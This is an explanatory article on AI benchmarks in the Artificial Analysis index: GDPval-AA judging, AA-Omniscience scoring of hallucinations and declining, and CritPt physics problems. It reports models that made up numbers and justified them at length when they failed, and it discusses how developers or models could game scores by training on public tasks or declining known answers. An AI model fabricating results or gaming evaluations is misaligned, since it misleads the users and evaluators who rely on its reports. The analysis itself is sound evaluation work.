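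The change of judges made little difference to the gap between the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the last leaderboard before the change, Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769, a gap of 121 points. In its announcement of v2, Artificial Analysis (2026) put them at 1638 and 1531, a gap of 107. Claude's implied win rate fell only from 67% to 65%. The turn limit changed at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judges, but it suggests that Gemini 3 Pro had judged both companies' models much as the new panel did.

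A panel of judges from three companies could still favor those companies' models over all others, but the GDPval-AA v2.1 leaderboard shows little sign of this. In late 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were within ten points of the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although one of the three judges is OpenAI's.

An impartial judge can still make mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two human experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and that OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts on 66%. Gemini 3 Pro, the judge in GDPval-AA, is a different model and may agree with experts more or less often.

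Random mistakes don't favor any model, but they make all models look closer than they are. The latest version, v2.1, allows for this with an extension of Bradley-Terry called Crowd-BT. In its standard form, the chance that the judge prefers A is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that A's work is really better and q is the judge's reliability. If p is 80% and q is 90%, the judge will prefer A only 74% of the time. Plain Bradley-Terry takes that 74% at face value and makes the gap in ratings too small. If Gemini 3 Pro often made random mistakes, the true gaps between the models in January were larger than the ratings showed.

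### Polish and correctness

A well-designed file can win a comparison despite errors in its content, even when humans do the grading. In OpenAI's study, Claude Opus 4.1 won overall and stood out for its formatting and slide layout, although GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt could improve GPT-5's results. They told the model to check its files for errors, convert them to images and look at every page before submitting. The stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared completely, and human graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Some of the gain may have come from more accurate content, because they asked for that as well. But in a close match, 5 percentage points correspond to about 35 Elo points, nearly as much as GPT-5.2's 39-point lead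 over Claude Opus 4.5, so a change in how carefully a model checks its pages could decide a ranking this close.

Scores with and without reasoning hint at what Gemini 3 Pro rewarded as a judge. In March, Claude Opus 4.5 scored no higher with reasoning (1400) than without it (1416). Reasoning may have made the content more accurate without affecting the judge's decisions. However, GPT-5.2 scored 1462 at xhigh and only 1232 without reasoning, so at least some of the improvements from reasoning did affect them.

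GDPval-AA v2 did little about this problem. Using three judges instead of one doesn't help if they all favor a good layout, and each still gives a single verdict on which submission responds better to the task. AA-Briefcase rates analysis and presentation separately and checks the facts against a list of criteria.

### Public tasks

Anyone can download the 220 tasks and their reference files, so contamination is possible. It matters less here than on a test like AIME 2025, because a model has to produce files that beat those of other models rather than just recall a number. But a developer could run its model on the 220 tasks many times, use a language model to choose the best results, and train on those. The model would then improve more at these tasks, and at producing work that such a judge prefers, than at office work in general.

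OpenAI can check for this because it has kept the other 1,100 tasks private. A model that did much better on the public tasks than on comparable private ones would be suspect. Artificial Analysis uses only the public set.

Version 2 kept the same 220 tasks. When it was released, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, objected that AI models were evaluating other AIs on public questions, according to Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions*. At the time, GDPval-AA had the highest weight in the index, at 20%.

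The company addressed the problem in September by changing the rest of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that private test material would make up 40% of the index's weight, twice as much as before, "to prevent gaming". GDPval-AA stayed in the index for the time being, and its tasks remained public.

### Comparison with human experts

Practitioners such as Adam Karvonen have found the outputs in their own field much worse than one would expect from the scores. A model could produce such work and still get a high rating in version 4.0, because the test compared models only with each other. GPT-5.2's rating of 1442 meant that its work was usually better than that of other models, but an expert might still have rejected it.

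Results also vary by field. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models came close to matching the experts in some occupations, while every model did badly in others, so an average over 44 occupations is a poor guide to any one of them. They also had experts review again the work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. About 29% of the resulting ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", meaning the work was unfit for use. In another 23%, the second expert preferred the model's version.

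Many people use these models in a chat app rather than in Stirrup, and the March leaderboard includes ratings for several apps on the same scale. Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning was rated 1400 in Stirrup but 1319 in the Claude Pro app with extended thinking. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1201 in Stirrup but 972 in Google's app. The settings may have differed in other ways, but a professional using the app may well get worse work than the model's main rating implies.

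In v2, Artificial Analysis tried to give the scale a human reference point by setting human performance at 1000. The first results were far above that, with Claude Fable 5 at 1818, Claude Opus 4.8 at 1638 and GPT-5.5 at 1531. Read literally, Opus 4.8's rating means its work would beat a human expert's in about 39 of 40 comparisons.

OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.2 allows a rough check. On the old scale, GPT-5.2 was 302 points below GPT-5.5. If the same gap held on the new scale, its rating would be about 1229, and it would beat human experts 79% of the time. OpenAI's figure was only 70.9%, even though it counted every tie as a success and Bradley-Terry counts a tie as half a win. The language models on the panel therefore seem to rate AI work more highly than OpenAI's graders did. The check is rough because the turn limit and the judges changed between the two scales. Mollick also criticized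 the human rating as unclear.

Artificial Analysis re-anchored the scale in September to make the ratings more stable. GDPval-AA v2.1 fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its highest effort setting, at 1600 instead of using human performance as the reference point. A rating of 1000 no longer has to correspond to human performance, so the newer ratings cannot be converted into win rates against experts.

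Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from the index in version 5.0, around the end of October 2026, but it continues as a separate test. On the v2.1 leaderboard about a month later, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. All three models had come out by October. Their margins of error were about 26 points, too large to show which model was best.

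## AA-Omniscience, the test of knowledge and false answers

AA-Omniscience consists of 6,000 short factual questions, which a model must answer from memory or decline. It made up an eighth of the index in version 4.0. Artificial Analysis developed the test itself and released it in November 2025, seven weeks before the new index.

Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that this encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. In coding, a failed attempt may do little harm because the programmer can see that the program doesn't work, but a made-up date or court case looks just like a real one. AA-Omniscience therefore takes off a point for each wrong answer.

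### How the questions were made

The questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. These fields account for 44% of US wages. The topics include 89 subtopics, such as taxation and Python data libraries.

An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people only reviewed the results. The agent took facts from authoritative publications, preferring the latest versions, and turned them into questions with a single short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. It then revised or discarded the weak ones. One draft question was which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the agent narrowed this to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded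 a question about the exact date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because that tests knowledge of one web page, not of Python.

Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many labs to make sure the final set was hard enough. The scores are therefore much lower than they would be on everyday questions. They also warn that their comparison of models may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

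### Declining and the four grades

The prompt names the topic and asks for only the answer. It tells the model to say so if it does not know the answer or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

A second language model then compares the response with the reference answer and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8.

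| Grade | Example response | Effect on the net score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | +1 |
| Partially correct | 25 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | −1 |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain of the exact value" | 0 |

A response can contain the right answer and still count as not attempted. In one of the grader's worked examples, a model says it does not know who first proposed a famous thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the model neither gains nor loses a point.

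### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

Artificial Analysis calculates three measures from the grades. If c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of questions not attempted, then

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which the company originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question.

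The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. With accuracy and the hallucination rate as percentages, the net score follows from the other two measures:

Net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy) / 100

The launch figures fit this formula. Gemini 3 Pro's 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate give 54 − 0.88 × 46 = 13.5, and Claude Opus 4.5's 43% and 58% give 43 − 0.58 × 57 = 9.9. VentureBeat reported net scores of 13 and 10, and rounding explains the small differences.

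*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* wrongly defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". Under that definition, Gemini 3 Pro would have answered 54% of the questions correctly and 88% incorrectly, which adds up to more than 100%. Its wrong answers were actually about 40% of the total. It declined or partly answered about 6% of the questions, compared with 24% for Claude.

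GPT-5.2 is harder to compare because the launch coverage left out its accuracy and hallucination rate. VentureBeat's 51% for an OpenAI model is the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2's predecessor, GPT-5.1. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* gives only net scores, −4 for GPT-5.2 and +2 for GPT-5.1. *AA-Omniscience*, an Artificial Analysis results page from a few months into version 4.0, lists GPT-5.2 at xhigh with an accuracy of 43.8%, a hallucination rate of 79.7% and a net score of −1.

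The same page lists Gemini 3 Pro at 16 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 13. All three models are about three points higher than in the first reports, although the models had not changed. The most likely reason is a change of grader. The grader in the paper was a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by August 2026 the company was using a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

### From the test to the index

The index uses accuracy and the hallucination rate separately instead of the net score:

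Index points = 6.25 × (accuracy + 1 − hallucination rate)

At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 received 6.25 × (0.43 + 0.42) = 5.3 points this way and Gemini 3 Pro received 6.25 × (0.54 + 0.12) = 4.1 points, although Gemini had the higher net score.

If the company had converted the net score to a scale from 0 to 100 and given it the whole 12.5%, Gemini would have been 0.2 points ahead of Claude instead of 1.2 behind. That 1.4-point change is larger than the one-point gap between the two models' totals.

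The table uses the more precise figures from the later results page. The net scores and index points come from applying the formulas above to those figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 49.9% | 33 | 6.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 55.9% | 90.9% | 16 | 4.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (with reasoning) | 45.7% | 59.8% | 13 | 5.37 |
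| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 37.7% | 60.6% | 0 | 4.82 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 43.8% | 79.7% | −1 | 4.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (with reasoning) | 17.4% | 26.2% | −4 | 5.70 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.9% | 32.5% | −31 | 4.28 |
| A model that declines everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 6.25 |

GPT-5.2 contributed 0.8 fewer points to the index at xhigh reasoning effort than at medium. It answered six percentage points more of the questions correctly at xhigh, but declined to answer far fewer of the rest, and its net score hardly changed. Reasoning added 1.3 index points for Claude Opus 4.5, improving both its accuracy and its hallucination rate, which were 40.7% and 75.4% without reasoning.

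A model can score much higher on this test without answering more questions correctly. Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was slightly less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, but its hallucination rate was 50% instead of 91%. That doubled the net score and added 2.5 index points.

### What each rule rewards

Under the net score, an answer with probability q of being right is worth q − (1 − q) points on average, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The prompt doesn't include this threshold, only the instruction that declining is better than being wrong. A model that declines at 60% confidence therefore follows the instruction but scores lower on average than if it had answered.

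The confidence a model needs to gain by answering depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which could have been set at something other than one point. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point, in which case a model would gain by answering whenever it was more than one-third confident. With that penalty, and using the launch figures, Gemini 3 Pro would score about 34 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 26, a wider gap than at one point. Claude would lead if the penalty were above about 1.5 points. At two points, it would score −23 and Gemini −27.

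A buyer can use this figure to choose between the two models. Claude was the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and otherwise Gemini was. The ratio of harm to good is well above 1.5 for a lawyer who might cite an invented case in court, and probably below it for someone looking for ideas to check later.

The index rule has no fixed threshold, because the hallucination rate is a share of the questions the model did not get right, and the number of those questions shrinks as the model learns more. As a result, a model can lose index points by learning a fact. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro takes 100 questions at its launch rates. It gets 54 right and 40.5 wrong, and it declines or partially answers the other 5.5. If it then learns the answer to one question it used to decline, its accuracy rises to 55%. But its 40.5 wrong answers are now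 a share of 45 questions instead of 46, so its hallucination rate rises from 88% to 90%. The sum in the index formula falls from 0.66 to 0.65, which lowers the model's index score by 0.06 points.

In general, with accuracy A and hallucination rate H as fractions, answering one more question raises the index only if the chance of being right is higher than

1 / (2 − A − H)

This comes to 1.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.3 for GPT-5.2. A probability cannot be higher than 1, so both models would have scored better by declining questions they knew the answer to. For Claude Opus 4.5 it is almost exactly 1, so another right answer made practically no difference. All three could still gain by learning the answers to questions they had been getting wrong.

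A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original paper, because only three scored above 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point out that no model came close to declining everything. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

Such a model would do better under the index rule, scoring 6.25 points, more than GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. To beat that score, a model's accuracy must be higher than its hallucination rate. Among the models with both figures on the later results page, only Gemini 3.1 Pro met that condition. Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model that answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly, would score higher on this test than Gemini 3 Pro.

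The net score is the better rule for ranking models because it always rises with a right answer and falls with a wrong one, whatever the model does on other questions. The index rule has the advantage of giving honesty its own share of the total, and users need the hallucination rate to tell whether a model will decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge. But adding that rate to accuracy produces a score that can fall when a model improves. No lab is likely to have exploited this, since the gain would have been small and users would have noticed a model that refused to answer.

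Artificial Analysis has since given accuracy twice the weight of avoiding false answers. The weights were 8% and 4% in version 4.1, announced in June 2026, and are 10% and 5% in version 5.0. Applying the current weights to the launch figures would shrink Claude Opus 4.5's advantage over Gemini 3 Pro from 1.2 points to 0.4. The threshold for answering becomes 1 / (3 − 2A − H), which is 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.64 for Claude, so both models would again gain by giving an answer they were certain of.

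### Knowledge, size and caution

The paper's main finding is that greater knowledge does not make a model better at declining questions it can't answer. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Grok 4 had one of 64%, so GPT-5's net score was about ten points lower. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the highest net score, 4.8, because it declined to answer more often.

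Jackson and colleagues compared models with open weights, whose sizes are public, and found that larger models had clearly higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was lower, at 51%. On the later results page, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with nine billion parameters, has half the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which is about 13 times as large, but a better net score (about −43 against −50) because it guesses less.

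This pattern is plausible. A larger model can store more facts, so accuracy rises with size, but whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact probably depends more on how its developers trained it. Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates in the paper, and the small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest of these, at 26%.

A model's net score also had little relation to its place in the Intelligence Index, which did not yet include this test. MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120B did well in the index but badly on this test. Llama 3.1 405B, already well behind the leading models on general tasks, outscored several newer models that ranked above it in the index.

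The best model also varied by domain. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller xAI model, Grok 4 Fast, was 16th overall but seventh in the science domain. A hospital or a law firm therefore learns more from the result for its own domain than from the overall score. It can't easily repeat the test for that domain, though, because Artificial Analysis published only 600 of the questions, which Jackson and colleagues consider too few for reliable results by domain.

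### Limits of the test

The grader is a language model and can make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidates with human graders and chose the one that agreed with them best, but they do not report how often it agreed. The grader's instructions are also inconsistent. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28. Such errors affect all models, though a model that tends to give extra digits may lose more from them.

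When Artificial Analysis changed graders in August 2026, it reported that most models' scores on the whole index changed by less than a point, although Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

Each model takes the test only once. Ten repeats with a sample of models gave standard deviations below 0.005. That is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.005 equals half a point of net score, so chance variation between runs is small. Faults in the questions are a bigger concern, because repeating the test doesn't remove them.

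The test can count a reasonable answer as a hallucination if the question is ambiguous. If a question has two defensible answers and the reference gives only one, a model that gives the other loses a point, while a model that declines to answer does not. An error in the reference answer has the same effect. Automatic filters missed some of these faults, which the company later corrected.

GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised all the questions, and the wording may suit models from the same family. The results show no obvious sign of this, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both had negative net scores. Many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries, so a model gets little credit for knowing a subject like Brazilian tax law.

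The test's clearest difference from everyday use is that it bans web search. Many chat products can look up facts, and a model that searches when it lacks a fact may never have to guess. Artificial Analysis defends the ban by arguing that a model needs knowledge to search well. In its example, MCP stands for Model Context Protocol in a question about AI tools, and a model that reads it as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

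That is a good reason to measure memory, but the results don't show how often a model with a search tool would give a false answer. The hallucination rate may be more useful for judging such a model, because a model that can detect when it lacks a fact can look it up. Jackson and colleagues suggest Claude 4.5 Haiku for this kind of use, although it answered only 16% of their questions correctly. They did not test whether it would search when it should.

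### Version 1.1 and the current leaders

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set on 27 October 2026, when it released version 5.0 of the index. AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, and added new ones. It also revised questions that were ambiguous or had errors, but did not say how many.

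Models' net scores were slightly lower, by two points on average with a median drop of 0.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. Removing easy questions lowers scores even if the models stay the same, and Artificial Analysis advises against directly comparing results from the two versions.

The company also published a new sample of questions and compared it with the private ones, as part of a wider move towards private test material. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the two sets across 86 models, with an average difference of 0.2 points. Because the company chose the public questions to produce matching results, this agreement does not show that the models were free of contamination. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its training data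 probably included the public ones.

The best scores have risen quickly. Under version 4.0 of the index, the leaders were eventually Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33, Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20, according to a later copy of the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. When v1.1 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 67, with an accuracy of 79%.

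Even this model often gives a false answer instead of declining when it doesn't give the right one. Its accuracy was 79% and its net score was 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. That is about 57% of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, a hallucination rate close to that of Claude Opus 4.5 a year earlier. Almost all of the improvement since that model has come from higher accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 is also accurate enough for the odd effect of the index formula to return, even with the new weights. If it correctly answered a question that it now declines, it would lose a small fraction of an index point.

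Google has made the most progress in reducing false answers. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the current test, at 4% each, while Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of about 90% on the old one. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

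## CritPt, the test of research physics

CritPt consists of physics problems like those a supervisor might give a new graduate student as a first research project. It made up 6.25% of the index in version 4.0.

CritPt is short for Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test and sounds like "critical point". More than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions wrote the problems. Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois led the project, according to Epoch AI.

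### What the test contains

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes 71 challenges, each a small research project with a definite final answer. The physicists also broke the challenges into 190 smaller questions called checkpoints. They published one challenge with its solution as an example, and the other 70 make up the scored test. Artificial Analysis grades only the full challenges.

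About a third of the challenges involve condensed matter physics, which studies solids and liquids, and about a quarter involve quantum information. Others deal with black holes, dark matter detectors, lasers or the growth of cells. Nearly half combine two or more fields.

PhD students, postdocs and professors based the challenges on their own research. Some took a published result and changed the conditions. Others applied a known method to a new system, or asked for a difficult intermediate step that a paper had skipped. A model therefore can't find the answer by searching the web, although the knowledge it needs is public. A challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average and usually went through at least three rounds of revision.

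### The published example

The public challenge is about errors in a quantum computer, which stores information in easily disturbed qubits. One way to protect the information is to spread it over extra qubits, so that disturbances can be detected. The scheme in this challenge spreads two qubits of information over four physical qubits. It can detect some errors but can't correct them, so the user has to throw away any run in which it detects one.

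The computer prepares its starting state with a series of gates, which are operations on one or two qubits. Each two-qubit gate goes wrong with probability p, in one of 15 equally likely ways. The solver has to find a formula in p for the fidelity F, which measures how close the final state is to the intended one, with 1 being a perfect match.

The first checkpoint uses a simple circuit with two of these gates and ignores error detection. Each gate links a separate pair of qubits. Of the 15 possible errors, 3 leave the pair's state unchanged and 12 spoil it, so a pair survives with probability 1 − 12p/15. Both must survive, which gives

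F = (1 − 12p/15)²

If gates fail 1% of the time, the fidelity is 98.4%.

The second checkpoint adds error detection to the same circuit. An error now gets through only if both pairs go wrong in matching ways, which happens with probability 16p²/75. Dividing this by the share of runs that the user keeps gives the remaining error:

F = 1 − (16p²/75) / (1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75)

With the same 1% failure rate, the remaining error falls from 1.6% to about 0.002%.

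The full challenge is much harder. It asks for the fidelity of a different starting state, whose circuit has five two-qubit gates and an extra qubit that serves as a further check. Each gate either works or fails in one of 15 ways, so there are 16⁵ combinations, or about a million. An error in an early gate can also spread through the later ones. The solver must work out which combinations escape detection and which of those damage the state. The answer is F = 1 − N/D, where

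N = 16p²/25 − 128p³/125 + 2048p⁴/3375 − 32768p⁵/253125

D = 1 − 68p/15 + 704p²/75 − 32768p³/3375 + 253952p⁴/50625 − 262144p⁵/253125

The physicist who designed the problem says that solving it requires writing code, and results from 2025 support this. Without running code, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got the first two checkpoints right in all five attempts but failed the full challenge every time. When it could run code, it solved the challenge in four of five attempts. When it could also search the web, it solved the challenge in only two.

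An expert who reviewed the responses found that models failing the last step never reported the failure, but made up numbers and justified them at length. The expert was more worried about the better models' occasional mistakes on the second checkpoint, because these were hidden in derivations that looked correct.

### From an answer to a score

Many results in physics are 0, 1/2 or π, which a model could guess. The contributors therefore asked for answers such as long decimals, large integers and complicated formulas. In the example, a model may derive that the fidelity must be 1 when p is 0, but this does not help it find the coefficients. When the contributors could not avoid a yes-or-no question, they asked several related ones and required every answer to be right.

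These answers are also easy for a program to check, so CritPt doesn't need a language model as judge. The grading software handles three kinds:

- For a number, it checks whether the answer is within a tolerance that an expert has set.
- For a formula, it uses SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to check whether the model's version is equivalent to the official one. A model can write the terms in a different order without losing credit.
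- For results that are too complicated to compare in this way, the model submits a Python function, and the software runs it on test cases that physicists have chosen.

The original test prompts the model twice. The model first solves the problem in ordinary text and mathematics, then copies its final answer into a code template, with instructions not to reason any further. This lets the model work on the physics without having to format the answer at the same time.

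Artificial Analysis sent the answers from each model's 350 attempts, five per challenge, to a grading server that CritPt's developers maintain. The solutions are private, and labs and researchers must apply to use the server.

This helps protect the answers, but the questions are public. A lab could pay physicists to solve them and train a model on the solutions. That would be expensive, but affordable for a company that spends billions on training.

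### Scores on the original version

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 led with about 11.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4.6%. These scores correspond to about 40, 32 and 16 correct answers in 350 attempts. GPT-5.2's lead of about eight answers over Gemini 3 Pro had little effect on the gap between their index scores.

Several models scored zero. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, so did every model that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-5 at minimum reasoning effort.

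An early report also gave GPT-5.2 a score of zero. The reason is unclear, but a technical fault is more likely than a real failure on every problem, because GPT-5 had already scored 5.7% and GPT-5.1 4.9%. GPT-5.2 may have used up its output limit on reasoning before it gave an answer, or its answers may not have reached the grading server in the right format.

The best score on the original version has roughly tripled since January. All the scores in this table are for models without tools.

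| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 5.7% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9.1% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 11.5% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 30.6% |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 35.7% |

The first score comes from Zhu and colleagues, and the second from The Decoder, which reported Artificial Analysis's results. The May figure comes from Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a project to build an AI agent for theoretical physics. The latest is from Artificial Analysis's *CritPt Benchmark*, which still tracks the original version.

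Most of the gain came between January and May, and the best score has risen only five points since. More reasoning no longer helps Claude Fable 5.2 much either. It scored 35.4% at max effort, one fewer correct answer than at xhigh.

This slowdown could mean that the remaining problems are too hard for current models, but the test itself may also be limiting their scores. Some problems need code that the models can't run, and its developers later found errors in the test.

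### CritPt v2

The authors and other physicists reviewed all 70 challenges for a second version, CritPt v2. They corrected typos, errors and questions that did not give enough information. A model could have lost points on such a question without making a mistake. If the problem left out an assumption, for example, the model might have made a reasonable one that differed from the author's and reached a different answer.

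Artificial Analysis also changed how it runs the test. Models now work in Stirrup, the harness it built for GDPval-AA, and can run Python code with the usual scientific libraries. They have no internet access and get up to 50 turns per problem. A single prompt replaces the original two, and the model submits its derivation along with its answer.

When v2 came out, seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts, so version 5.0 of the index counts only the other 40. Artificial Analysis keeps the list of these 40 private.

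GPT-6 Astra led on this hard subset in October 2026 with 72%, as Artificial Analysis reported when it released version 5.0. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 69%, and Claude Opus 5.5, which led the index overall, scored 61%. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weights model, 45%, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

In November the company adopted the test authors' improvements to the grading software and regraded every model. The October scores predate this change. The new scores are probably a little higher, as they were after the index changed graders in August, but this is a guess.

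### Why 72% and 11.5% are not comparable

The rise from 11.5% to 72% makes progress look faster than it was, because the newer models could run code. GPT-5's score on the original test rose from 5.7% to 10.6% when it had a code tool. If code had helped GPT-5.2 by the same proportion, it would have scored about 21% in January. The corrected questions probably raised scores too, but it is hard to tell by how much.

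Leaving out the 30 easiest problems has the opposite effect. If GPT-6 Astra was one of the seven models that always solved them, its score on all 70 would be

(30 × 100% + 40 × 72%) / 70 = 84%

A model that solved only the 30 easy problems would score 43% on the full set. No model has scored that high on the original version, even though it contains the same easy problems in their uncorrected form. The change in conditions therefore accounts for a large part of the rise.

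A fairer comparison is how many problems models solve reliably when they can run code. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as consistently solved if a model got it right in at least four of five attempts. In 2025, GPT-5 with a code tool consistently solved 6 of the 70 challenges. No other company's model consistently solved any, though GPT-5 was the only model they tested with tools. About a year later, seven models solved at least 30 of the 70 in every attempt. The corrections may have helped but are unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

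### What the test can show about research

CritPt is good evidence that models can carry out long and unfamiliar calculations in physics. A model can't simply recall the answers, and it has to get every step right to reach a formula like the one in the example. The best models also do this in many fields, while a graduate student could normally solve only the problems close to their own field.

The test covers only part of research, though. Each problem comes with stated assumptions and notation, and an expert has already found the answer. Physicists also have to choose a question worth asking, notice when an assumption is wrong, and decide whether to trust a surprising result. In the experimental problems, a model designs or interprets an experiment but never has to deal with a faulty instrument.

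The software grades only the final answer, so a score can also understate or overstate a model's ability. A model that makes a small mistake in the last line gets the same zero as one that made no progress. A model can reach the right answer through a faulty argument, although the form of the answers makes this unlikely.

The physicists who worked on the test judged its challenges similar to warm-up exercises for junior graduate students, but they did not test any students on them. A score of 72% therefore doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than a student.

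Commentators in January took the low scores as a sign that models were far from real scientific reasoning. A few weeks earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro led with 9.1%, The Decoder had similarly written that even the top systems fell far short of acting as autonomous scientists, and that supporting roles on well-defined tasks were more realistic.

The January scores were a weak basis for a general verdict on scientific reasoning. Models had to work without code on problems that some physicists would not attempt without a computer, and some of the questions had errors. The verdict was also out of date in less than a year, when the best models could solve most of the problems, including most of the hard ones. Zhu and colleagues had written that a model able to solve the challenges reliably would be "a major breakthrough in AI for science". They also thought that the test might stay difficult for new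 models for a substantial time, but 30 of its problems became too easy for the leading models in about a year.

The Decoder's narrower point about autonomous scientists is harder to assess. CritPt consists entirely of well-defined tasks, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could run a research project by itself. Artificial Analysis now also runs FrontierPhysics, a BenchFlow test that comes closer to measuring that ability. Agents review the literature, run simulations or analyses, and submit their results with a manuscript.

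## The seven tests kept from the previous version

Artificial Analysis kept seven tests from the previous version, and they made up nearly two thirds of the weight in version 4.0. By January 2026, the best models scored close to the maximum on some of these tests, but their scores still differed clearly on others.

### The January scores

The last column multiplies GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 by the weight of the test.

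| Test | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | Claude Opus 4.5 (with reasoning) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2's lead over Claude in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 84.8% | 89.5% | – | −0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 44.0% | 44% | 44% or less | 0.0 |
| SciCode | 52.1% | 49.5% | – | 0.2 |
| AA-LCR | 72.7% | 74% | – | −0.1 |
| IFBench | 75.4% | 58% | – | 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.3% | 86.6% | 91.9%* | 0.2 |
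| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.4% | 28.4% | 37.5%* | 0.9 |

The GPT-5.2 scores come from LLMBase's *Claude 4.1 Opus (Reasoning) vs GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, as the page stood on 10 January. All the Claude scores except the one for Terminal-Bench Hard come from Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Reasoning)*, which republished Artificial Analysis's data in April. For Terminal-Bench Hard, the table uses the 44% that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November. That was the highest score of any model at the time, so Gemini 3 Pro cannot have scored higher. Asterisks mark Google's own results, from Hassabis and colleagues, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

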